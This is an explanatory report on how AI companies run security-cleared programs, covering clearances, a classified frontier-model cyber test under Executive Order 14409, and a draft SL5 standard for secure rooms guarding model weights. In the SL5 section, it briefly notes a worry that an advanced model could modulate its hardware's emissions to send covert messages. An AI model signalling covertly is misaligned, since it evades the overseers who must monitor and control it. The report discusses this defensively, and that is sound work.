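# Running security-cleared programs inside AI companies: burdens and risks

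## What a security-cleared program is and why AI companies have them

A security-cleared program consists of the people, rooms, computers and procedures a private company uses to handle classified information, which a government restricts by law to people it has approved. In the United States, companies that build weapons, satellites or software for the military and intelligence agencies have run such programs for decades, while developers of large AI models started more recently. Anthropic was recruiting a security officer for classified work in late 2024, OpenAI now has an industrial security team, and Elon Musk's xAI has advertised for engineers with Top Secret clearances.

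### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The US classifies information at three levels, based on the harm officials would expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. These definitions appear in the federal rule that binds cleared companies, 32 CFR Part 117, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020).

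Some secrets carry restrictions beyond their classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from an agency's sources and methods, and people can see it only within access systems that the Director of National Intelligence sets up. Special access programs similarly restrict other particularly sensitive information. Data on the design of nuclear weapons has its own category, Restricted Data, for which the Department of Energy writes the rules. An AI developer can encounter any of these. For example, a report on how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks may reveal how American spies found out, and testing whether a chatbot helps with nuclear bomb design requires an examiner who knows the right answers.

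A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to receive classified information up to a stated level. To see a classified document, a company's employee needs a clearance at the right level, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, meaning that someone who already holds the information has determined that the employee's task requires it. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who keeps a Pentagon system running has no right to read the threat reports that the company's head of security receives.

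A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company, rather than a particular building, is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. That level also limits what staff may see on the company's contracts. In a company cleared to Secret, even employees with personal Top Secret clearances may not read Top Secret material on those contracts. The company needs separate approval from the overseeing agency to store classified material on its premises. A company can therefore have a facility clearance but keep no classified material in its offices, with its employees reading it only at government sites.

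### Who oversees cleared companies

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does most of the oversight, both for the department and for other agencies that have signed agreements with it. The Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security keep authority over their own classified information. DCSA's inspectors usually announce their visits but don't have to, and they may examine every area and container under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and the top executive responsible certifies the result in writing.

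A government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor a company for one; the company cannot apply for itself. The government must also have a real need for the company to access classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which it may have to mitigate before the government will clear it. Under the rule in eCFR, the senior management official, who is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability, needs a clearance at the same level as the company's. Other directors and executives with influence over the business must either get clearances too or accept a formal board resolution that excludes them from classified information and affirms that they cannot harm the classified work. An AI company with foreign citizens among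 its leaders would have to consider that resolution carefully, since those leaders would keep their positions but lose access to information about part of the business.

The facility security officer, who must normally be a US citizen, runs the program day to day. Anthropic's *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, a job advertisement from late 2024, describes typical duties: processing clearance requests, briefing staff before they gain access and debriefing them when they lose it, marking and tracking classified documents, authorizing couriers, briefing travelers, helping design secure rooms and their alarms, and investigating violations. Anthropic asked for 20 to 25 years of experience in cybersecurity or government security and offered $340,000 to $400,000. xAI's *Facility Security Officer*, a vacancy that has since closed, offered $100,000 to $200,000 plus equity, so the two jobs were presumably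 rather different despite sharing a title.

The officer's work includes some uncomfortable reporting. The company must tell its overseers about any information, beyond mere rumor, that casts doubt on a cleared employee's character or reliability, and about contacts that suggest a foreign service is trying to recruit someone. It must also report possible espionage or sabotage in writing to the nearest FBI office. AI company employees who came from university laboratories may never have worked for an employer with these duties.

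### Three reasons to hold secrets

A developer may want access to classified information to defend itself, serve customers who do classified work, or take part in government tests of its models. Each purpose involves different information and requires different people.

Defense depends mainly on threat intelligence, which is information on who attacks, how, and with what tools. The asset most worth defending is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. A handful of people could use threat intelligence, chiefly the head of security, some senior defenders and the executives who decide what to spend. They might not need a classified computer at work, because they could read reports in a government office. The difficulty would be turning what they had read into changes on an ordinary company network.

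AI companies are hiring for this kind of defense. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, counts 33 people Anthropic hired for counterintelligence work in 2026 through mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes the same recruiting at OpenAI. But former intelligence officers do not keep their access to secrets when they change employers, and they need a sponsor's contract and a need-to-know like anyone else. Ma's figures therefore reflect how much Anthropic worries about spies, but they are a poor guide to the size of its cleared cadre, the small group of staff who hold clearances and may see the secrets the company receives.

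Some companies can also get threat intelligence through a lighter process than the full industrial program. Under a separate section of the rule in eCFR, the Department of Homeland Security can clear people at critical infrastructure companies and share classified cyber threat data with them. The department itself does most of a facility security officer's work. This approval does not count as a facility clearance or allow access to other classified work. It might be enough for a developer that wanted classified information only to protect itself, if the department accepted the company.

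When an AI company serves classified customers, the secrets belong to the customer: the documents that analysts feed to a model, the questions they ask, and the layout of the network the model runs on. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer whose models US officials could use on classified networks, and that Pentagon officials later said they had also cleared xAI's and OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* also mentions OpenAI's agreement to let the Pentagon deploy its models on a classified network.

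This work mostly requires engineers who install and repair things. An xAI vacancy on an outside job board, Duke Capital Partners' *Member of Technical Staff*, requires a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a counterintelligence polygraph, and lists up to 75% travel to classified computing sites. The researchers who trained the model don't need to know anything about what happens there. xAI has also split its government business in two. It neither requires nor expects a clearance for the job in a second posting, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, which is on a newly formed team that serves civilian agencies.

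Government testing adds another kind of secret: the questions, the correct answers, the pass mark and sometimes the results. Anthropic's advertisement for a security officer linked the job to testing models with government agencies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a 2026 court filing quoted by longform.social, the company said that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. The government has since added a classified threshold for cyber capability under Executive Order 14409. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) notes that many details of the new process remain confidential even though it could influence how companies develop advanced AI.

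The most useful people for testing a model are those who know it best. A researcher who helped train it can often tell whether it failed a question because it lacks the ability or because the examiner prompted it badly. But many of these researchers cannot join a cleared program. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that a significant portion of the AI experts in America are not US citizens, so they cannot get clearances reserved for citizens. The industrial rule allows a limited authorization for non-citizens, but only up to Secret, so it would not help with a Top Secret test.

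### The case for access

The argument for letting developers see intelligence starts from the fact that they see only part of what state hackers do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, cite AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. Developers therefore see some state hackers as customers who misuse their products. An intelligence service may be watching the same hackers choose targets and build tools, which a company has no lawful way to observe for itself.

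In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that state attackers coordinate their campaigns and share tools, while defenders often work alone. Government agencies have threat intelligence and offensive skills that private security teams cannot get, and a company that has no system for vetting its staff cannot receive the classified part. Gekker and colleagues also doubt that any company could reach Security Level 5 (SL5) on its own. SL5 is protection meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They estimate that reaching it would take at least five years, with active support from the national security agencies.

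Their paper also ranks possible priorities. After interviews with senior specialists, 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This supports the idea that AI companies and governments tell each other too little, but it is weaker evidence for clearances. The item covers incident reports, near misses and software flaws passed between rival companies, so a participant could have scored it highly without considering classified material. Government-style background checks, which bear more directly on clearances, came tenth in cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance.

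Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND, the research institute where other authors work, had independent reviewers read the disclosure and check the paper for bias. This conflict of interest seems to matter more for the paper's advice on testing and audits than for its advice on sharing.

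People still disagree about how much of the useful intelligence has to stay secret. Agencies can write a tearline, a version of a report for people with a lower clearance or none, and Gekker and colleagues themselves suggest that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could help surface unclassified information on how states target AI laboratories' staff. The address of a hostile server is almost as useful without an account of how the agency found it. But an agency may be unable to write a warning that a foreign service has recruited someone at a particular supplier without exposing the source. If most of what developers lack is like the server address, they need better tearlines and very few clearances, but if it is like the warning about the supplier, they need cleared people. Outsiders can hardly settle this, because they would have to read the reports.

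### What the public record shows

The rule limits public information about clearances by forbidding companies to use their facility clearances for advertising or promotion. It does allow them to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so much of what the public can learn about AI companies' clearances comes from their recruiting.

The evidence is clearest for Anthropic. An early job advertisement, *Head of Public Sector Security*, was for someone to guide the company through the facility clearance process. By about August 2026, another, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, referred to the company's facility clearances, in the plural, and to contracts with both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk months earlier, and in that dispute Anthropic told a court, "Those clearances remain in place today." The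 program was still tiny, and the new hire would be the second person on the industrial security team since it began.

OpenAI looks busier, judging by two of its job advertisements. *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, which is undated, describes running both SCI and special access programs and overseeing the accreditation of secure rooms. *Personnel Security Specialist* mentions a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance and access cases. This work would normally require a facility clearance, though neither advertisement states that OpenAI has one or at what level. The evidence that xAI has a clearance is weaker still. A company must appoint a facility security officer to get a clearance, so xAI's vacancy for that role is equally consistent with applying for a clearance and already having one.

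A model's approval for classified networks also does not show that the company's staff see classified information, because an agency can run the software on its own machines without giving them access to any. The advertisements leave out how many employees hold clearances, which agencies sponsor them and, most important for the argument about defense, whether any developer regularly receives classified threat intelligence.

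### Four burdens

Whatever its purpose, a cleared program imposes requirements on a developer that ordinary security does not. For example, holding sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the most closely held intelligence. Someone has to get the facility accredited, run it and keep it ready for inspection.

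Staffing is a second burden, and money only partly relieves it. The rule requires companies to request clearances for the minimum number of employees the work needs and forbids them to build up a "cache of cleared employees". A developer that expects classified security requirements next year therefore cannot clear fifty engineers now as a precaution. The employees it does clear are not interchangeable, because need-to-know limits each of them to particular work.

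Another risk is spillage, which happens when classified information ends up on a system, or with a person, not approved for it. The company must begin an inquiry as soon as it learns of a violation, report promptly if the inquiry confirms a loss or compromise, and submit a final report that names whoever was mainly responsible and describes any discipline. Spillage is a particular concern for AI developers because their staff copy text into chat windows, shared code, logs and training data throughout the day, and a single classified paragraph could spread widely before anyone noticed.

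The fourth burden is that people have to build controls without being allowed to see the reasons for them. Suppose the cleared cadre reads that a foreign intelligence service can defeat a certain kind of lock on the model weights. The uncleared engineers who build or run the affected systems would have to replace the lock. They can learn what to build but not why, so they cannot easily judge whether a cheaper design would do, or notice that the requirement misses the real weakness. Anthropic already recruits people who can turn government compliance language into engineering requirements. These people can show engineers the original text of a published standard, but they have to leave out the explanation when the standard is classified, and an engineer who asks whether an exception would be safe may get no answer.

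## Executive Order 14409: a classified test for frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, creating the clearest current case of AI companies acting on a secret standard. The order directs federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and it invites developers to hand over their most capable models before release. Only people with clearances may see the test, but engineers without clearances do most of the work that follows from a result.

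### The steps in the order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text in the Federal Register, tells three officials to build the test: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The three officials had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

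They must also determine a threshold of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. On a strict reading, those words cover only the choice of threshold. But Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and Nolan, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), take them to cover the decision on each model too. If they are right, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

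A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against leaks or theft by insiders. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners," outside organizations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

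The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so the public launch could come considerably more than 30 days after the handover. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an earlier draft that would have asked for more, with access at least 90 days before public release. A client note from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

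The order doesn't require developers to take part, and it expressly rules out using the frontier-model section to create a mandatory license or permit. It also doesn't require anyone to change a covered model, so any demand to do so has to come from outside the order. Exceeding the threshold means only that the government would like to see the model early, so the test isn't one that a model passes or fails.

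The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which sets the terms on which developers hand over models. The White House has not published the framework.

| Part of the process | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and scoring | Classified | Wording of the order |
| Threshold for a covered model | Almost certainly classified | Inferred: officials set it through the classified process |
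| Result for a particular model | Unclear | The order allows agencies to share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Framework for handing over models | Unpublished | White House decision; the order requires neither secrecy nor publication |
| Names of trusted partners | Unpublished | No public list or selection criteria |

This difference matters inside a company. An employee who describes a classified test to an uncleared colleague has caused a spillage. Sharing an unpublished framework might break a confidentiality agreement, but the company could ask the White House to let more of its staff read it, and they wouldn't need clearances. Officials could still have classified an annex or some passages of the framework without outsiders knowing.

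### Who saw the framework

The White House met its deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin reported on August 3 in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft and various smaller companies. 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the total at more than ten.

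People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from August 4, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The reported definition also differs from the order's, which mentions only cyber capability and doesn't exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer trying to predict whether its next model will be covered therefore has to deal with both a secret threshold and two vague terms.

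The same people told Axios that during the 30-day review the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and that the developer's employees "would be limited from accessing models". Officials from various parts of the administration would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

Smaller and open-source developers objected that the process could favor the large companies. Nolan reports that they worried customers would shift toward closed models that looked "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model at all. Others thought being left out of the process might help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. In September more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework,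 arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories while everyone else had to work without seeing it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, repeats a report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the August conversations, though Forlini's account suggests that some were included.

A startup whose closed model is approaching the frontier may need someone cleared to receive a classified result, but it can hardly show that need if it doesn't know whether the framework applies to it.

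The White House has said little in reply. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) repeats an official's statement that "discussions with industry about next steps are underway". Presidential advisers did tell the companies at the August meeting that the government would not start voluntary tests of open-weight models for now, according to 高. That told open developers where they stood on testing but didn't answer their complaint about the market. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed who had access to it among the things outsiders could not establish.

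### How voluntary the review is

The government had already shown in June that it could stop a release without using the order. According to Forlini, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. 高 reports that later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and that officials approved early customers one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse.

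The NSA's role has since grown. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the result in some ways resembles a secret regulatory regime.

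VandeHei doesn't name the models or connect the rejections to the classified benchmark. Officials may have relied on the benchmark, a separate examination or a private conversation with an executive. The report is good evidence that secret government judgments now affect release decisions, but it gives no evidence of how much the companies' engineers learned about those judgments.

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps messages and payments secret, was going much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't tell whether all the companies had complied. A Reuters report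 the same weekend, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say all three paused, Anthropic from October and Google from November.

The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering two rules for this research. One would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and the other would give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The agency had shared both with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

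### Verdict, requirement and reason

Someone at a company who learns the result of a classified test may want to pass on a verdict, a requirement or a reason to the people who must act on it, and what they can say depends on which of these it is. A verdict is whether the model is covered. A requirement is something the company now has to do, such as blocking a type of request or holding the release until a certain date. A reason explains the verdict or the requirement. It might include which tasks the model solved, why officials put the threshold where they did, and perhaps which foreign service already uses the technique.

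The order directs agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify whether an assessment includes the reasons, whether recipients need clearances, or what they may repeat to colleagues. The published accounts of the framework don't cover this either, so what a cleared employee may say has to be inferred from the general rules on clearances and need-to-know.

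Suppose a cleared employee learns from the NSA that a new model is covered. If the agency treats that fact as unclassified, the employee can tell the product team, subject to any nondisclosure terms the company accepted. If the fact is classified, the employee can't tell the team or confirm a correct guess, even if they think disclosure would be harmless, because only the government can declassify it. The company would then need wording that the agency had approved, perhaps only that the release to partners will move to the 14th.

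A classified verdict would be hard to keep from the staff anyway. The order's 30-day access applies to covered models, and Axios's sources expect employees to lose some of their access during that period. An engineer who could no longer use a new model could infer that the model was covered. The company could hide the verdict by restricting access to every model shortly before release, but this would disrupt its work even when a model wasn't covered.

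Verdicts can also reveal the threshold. A developer could score its models on its own hacking test. If a version that scores 60 is not covered and one that scores 80 is, the threshold probably lies between those scores. Submitting a version that scores 70 would halve the range, and another submission would halve it again. This works only if the company's test measures roughly the same abilities as the secret one, but the possibility gives the NSA a reason to guard even a yes-or-no verdict, or to limit how often a company may ask for one.

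Requirements are easier to pass on. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an example from June, a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about the plan for a limited rollout and said the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". Staff learned enough to rearrange a launch, although the quoted lines give no technical reason for the limits. However, the memo predates the framework, and nothing suggests that Altman was avoiding mention of a classified result.

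A team that has to build safeguards needs more than a date. If the government wants the model to stop helping users find flaws in a certain kind of industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves, uncleared engineers can build a filter and write their own questions to test it. But they can't compare those questions with the tasks in the classified test, so they may block too little, or block so much that the people who maintain the controllers can't use the model. The government could describe the dangerous requests more exactly, but that would tell the engineers which ability worried the examiners, and the agency may want to keep that secret.

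Not knowing why a model was covered would hamper the researchers who train it most. If the model solved the secret tasks only because the examiners had connected it to a particular software tool, restricting the tool might work as well as retraining and cost far less. A researcher who knows only that the model is covered can't suggest this. The reported framework also limits access during the review, which could prevent the team from repeating the examiners' result, depending on how strictly officials apply the limits. And because officials want models that are nearly ready for release, results would arrive when retraining would delay the launch most. Companies would probably prefer an extra filter or a narrower release, even where changing the model itself would be safer.

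A cleared colleague could partly solve this problem by comparing the engineers' proposed fixes with the classified finding and telling them only whether each fix is enough. The colleague wouldn't give reasons, but each answer would still reveal a little about the finding. A few cleared people would also become responsible for technical judgments across the whole company, and they may not know the system well enough to make them. Alternatively, the agency could write unclassified practice tasks that expose the same weakness without resembling the real ones. Neither the order nor the reported framework mentions either method.

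The test could also be wrong. Liu objects that experts outside the government can't catch its errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, assess the evaluation standards. The agencies would keep the final decision. Uncleared engineers still wouldn't learn the reasons for a verdict, but they would have better grounds to trust it. Liu concedes that adding another assessor would require more time and resources, and the delay would matter to a developer waiting to release a model.

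In the cryptography dispute, by contrast, the company's own researchers made the discoveries that worry the government, so they already know why it is concerned. One of the sources told Reuters that officials may now classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to see it. If the clearance rule takes effect, companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve key research for American staff. Altman has accepted the government's authority here, saying on a podcast that "who sees what when" was for officials to decide.

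The pause has already set Anthropic's cryptography research back nearly two months, according to one of the sources, who compared this with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI models in general, so they don't show that Anthropic has lost two-thirds of its lead in cryptography. A clearance rule could slow the work for longer than the pause has, since each researcher would have to wait for approval, and those who didn't get it would have to hand over their projects without being told what became of them.

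## Secure rooms: the draft SL5 standard for AI laboratories

Employees must read sensitive compartmented information in an accredited room. Some security specialists want AI developers to build similar rooms for their own secrets, above all the model weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force. This nonprofit began work in March 2025 and draws on about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center firms. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

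The standard is still a preliminary draft. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists it as version 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4. The standard is designed to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

### The enclosure

The draft divides a company's buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is any place from which someone can reach the protected information over the network, including a researcher's desk as well as the data center. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The Red Zones share a network with no outside connections. Within that network, isolated areas called Weight Enclaves hold the machines that work directly on the most sensitive models, which the draft calls "covered models". The company decides which models are covered, and the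 term is unrelated to the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409.

Thiergart and colleagues' requirements for rooms borrow from the U.S. government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 705* (ICD 705, 2010) sets uniform physical and technical requirements across the intelligence agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details, including the spacing of screws.

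A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Many office walls stop at the suspended ceiling, leaving a gap that a person could climb or listen through. The government's standard SCIF wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. It has three layers of gypsum board on studs, sound-absorbing fill, and sealant along the top and bottom. If staff leave classified material out overnight and the building has no outer layers of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood to slow an intruder. Large air ducts need bars or grilles.

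The draft requires soundproofing to one of two government grades. Under Sound Group 3, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Sound Group 4 makes even brass music faint or inaudible from outside, and the government requires it for rooms with amplified sound, such as video conference rooms.

Computers also give off weak radio signals and disturb the power supply, and a skilled spy can use these effects to work out what a machine is processing. The government calls the countermeasures TEMPEST. A Red Zone needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning, and all its equipment must use cables because the draft bans wireless devices. Machines in a Weight Enclave that process covered models also need shielded cabinets that cut signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Another reason for the cabinets is that Thiergart and colleagues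 worry an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send covert messages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings.

Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside the room. Under the draft, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secrets are locked in government-approved safes, and five minutes otherwise. A company can't put a running server in a safe every night, so a data hall would presumably need the five-minute response, and guards would have to be on site or very close. After an alarm at a government SCIF, someone with SCI access must also arrive, normally within 60 minutes, to inspect the inside and reset the alarm. A company with few cleared staff would therefore have to keep one of them on call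 every night.

At each entrance to a Red Zone, people pass through a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has followed an authorized person in. The draft is stricter than the government's specifications on this and several other points.

| Feature | Government SCIF in the United States | Red Zone in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | As few as possible, and none that open | None, unless safety codes require them |
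| Entrance | Vestibule recommended where practical | Interlocking double doors everywhere |
| Radio shielding | Where a government specialist directs it | Standard |
| Wireless equipment | Only with special approval | Banned |
| Alarm response when secrets stay out | 15 minutes with outer layers of security, otherwise 5 | 5 minutes |
| Who approves the room | A government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
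| Who may enter without an escort | People with approved SCI access | Staff in the company's highest vetting tier |

### Company secrets, company approval

The draft's secure rooms protect the company's own secrets, mainly covered models, instead of classified information. A developer can therefore start without a sponsor or a government contract, but the company also approves its own room. Unlike a government accrediting official, who has no stake in the developer's release schedule, a chief security officer works for executives who may be waiting to move a research team in. An outside assessor could reduce this conflict of interest.

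A private vetting scheme replaces security clearances. The company gives every position a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's questionnaire for clearance applicants, and the company checks it against sources a private employer may lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the candidate and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

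Staff obligations also grow with the level. Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must give notice of their travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

The draft calls the top level a "clearance", but holding it gives no right to see classified information. However, a private scheme could admit foreign researchers who can't get a US clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests export controls as a model. US arms export rules don't bar access based on nationality alone, and in some cases they let a company screen employees for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel there.

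### What a government SCIF adds

A room built to the SL5 draft would not be a SCIF, even with identical walls, because an agency must need a SCIF for classified work and assign an official to accredit it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises companies to coordinate their security plans with the official before they design the room, order materials or sign contracts. The official must approve a construction security plan before the company awards the building contract. The builders should be US companies that use US citizens or, if that isn't possible, permanent residents, and the official must approve extra precautions for anyone else.

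Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) lists design reviews, on-site inspections and testing as parts of accreditation. Once a secure room is open, its security officer must inspect it every year and send the results to the accrediting official.

A developer that built an SL5 room before finding a sponsor might have more trouble with its construction records than with the construction itself. The government's specifications cover a similar case, where an agency wants to convert a room for a special access program into a SCIF. If the construction records are incomplete, the accrediting official can refuse to accredit the room. The specifications also warn that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim their prefabricated rooms can be accredited without changes.

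A company with only a few cleared people may not need a full SCIF. An official can approve a "temporary secure working area" for up to 12 months, in which people handle or discuss SCI for less than 40 hours a month. It needs no special construction, apart from soundproofing if people will discuss SCI there, but nobody may store SCI in it. This could suit a head of security and two or three colleagues who meet a visiting official once a week to review threat reports, but not engineers who need a classified computer all day.

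### Cost and waiting time

Plante Moran, an accounting and advisory firm, says larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot and smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. At those rates, a 1,000-square-foot reading room would cost about $1 million, and a 10,000-square-foot office about $5 million. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* (2025) gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), by a facilities security manager at Honeywell, puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space.

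These figures come from the industry. The U.S. *Senate Report 119-51* describes a provision that would require an official estimate, but only of what the federal government would spend to bring the intelligence agencies' SCIFs into compliance. The per-square-foot figures also don't describe large AI data centers, where power lines and cooling pipes would have to pass through the shielded walls in many places.

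The wait may matter more to a developer than the price. *Leasing SCIF Space*, a guide for landlords and tenants from the law firm Holland & Knight (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), estimates that accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, possibly longer as demand rises. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. The estimates are compatible if much of the accreditation work happens during design and construction. Stolley and colleagues also expected delays for vault doors, special seals and the foil that blocks radio signals.

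The rules are also changing. According to the Security Industry Association, a January 2025 memo required owners to bring all SCIFs up to the current ICD 705 requirements by the end of 2028. Cushman & Wakefield reports that on May 4, 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, which many contractors had used to schedule their work around the 2028 deadline. The 2021 specifications remain in force until a revised version appears, and accredited rooms may have to meet the new rules too. A developer that builds now could need a second round of construction within a few years.

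Renting can shorten the wait. Some landlords offer accredited space at a higher rent, and a tenant may be able to use a modular or portable SCIF if the building allows it. Stolley and colleagues advise tenants to have the lease specify who maintains the room, whether the landlord will approve later upgrades, and whether the tenant can leave if the landlord can't complete them.

Companies can also share SCIFs, but only with permission. Spangler and Adler, who have both worked in security for intelligence agencies, explain in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that contractors own their SCIFs, but the agency that holds the contract approves each one. A second agency must then ask to use the same room. Spangler and Adler argue that sharing should be the default because all SCIFs follow the same directive. They blame distrust between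 agencies for extra cost and delay, which affect small and medium-sized companies most. An AI developer that serves two agencies therefore can't assume that one room will be enough.

### Working inside

According to the Security Industry Association, most secure rooms look like ordinary offices, apart from unusual locks, heavy doors and the absence of personal electronics. In an American SCIF, an accrediting official may allow a simple device that doesn't record or transmit, such as a calculator. Smartphones are in the highest risk category. Medical devices need a technical review before anyone can bring them in, which could affect employees whose hearing aids or insulin pumps transmit.

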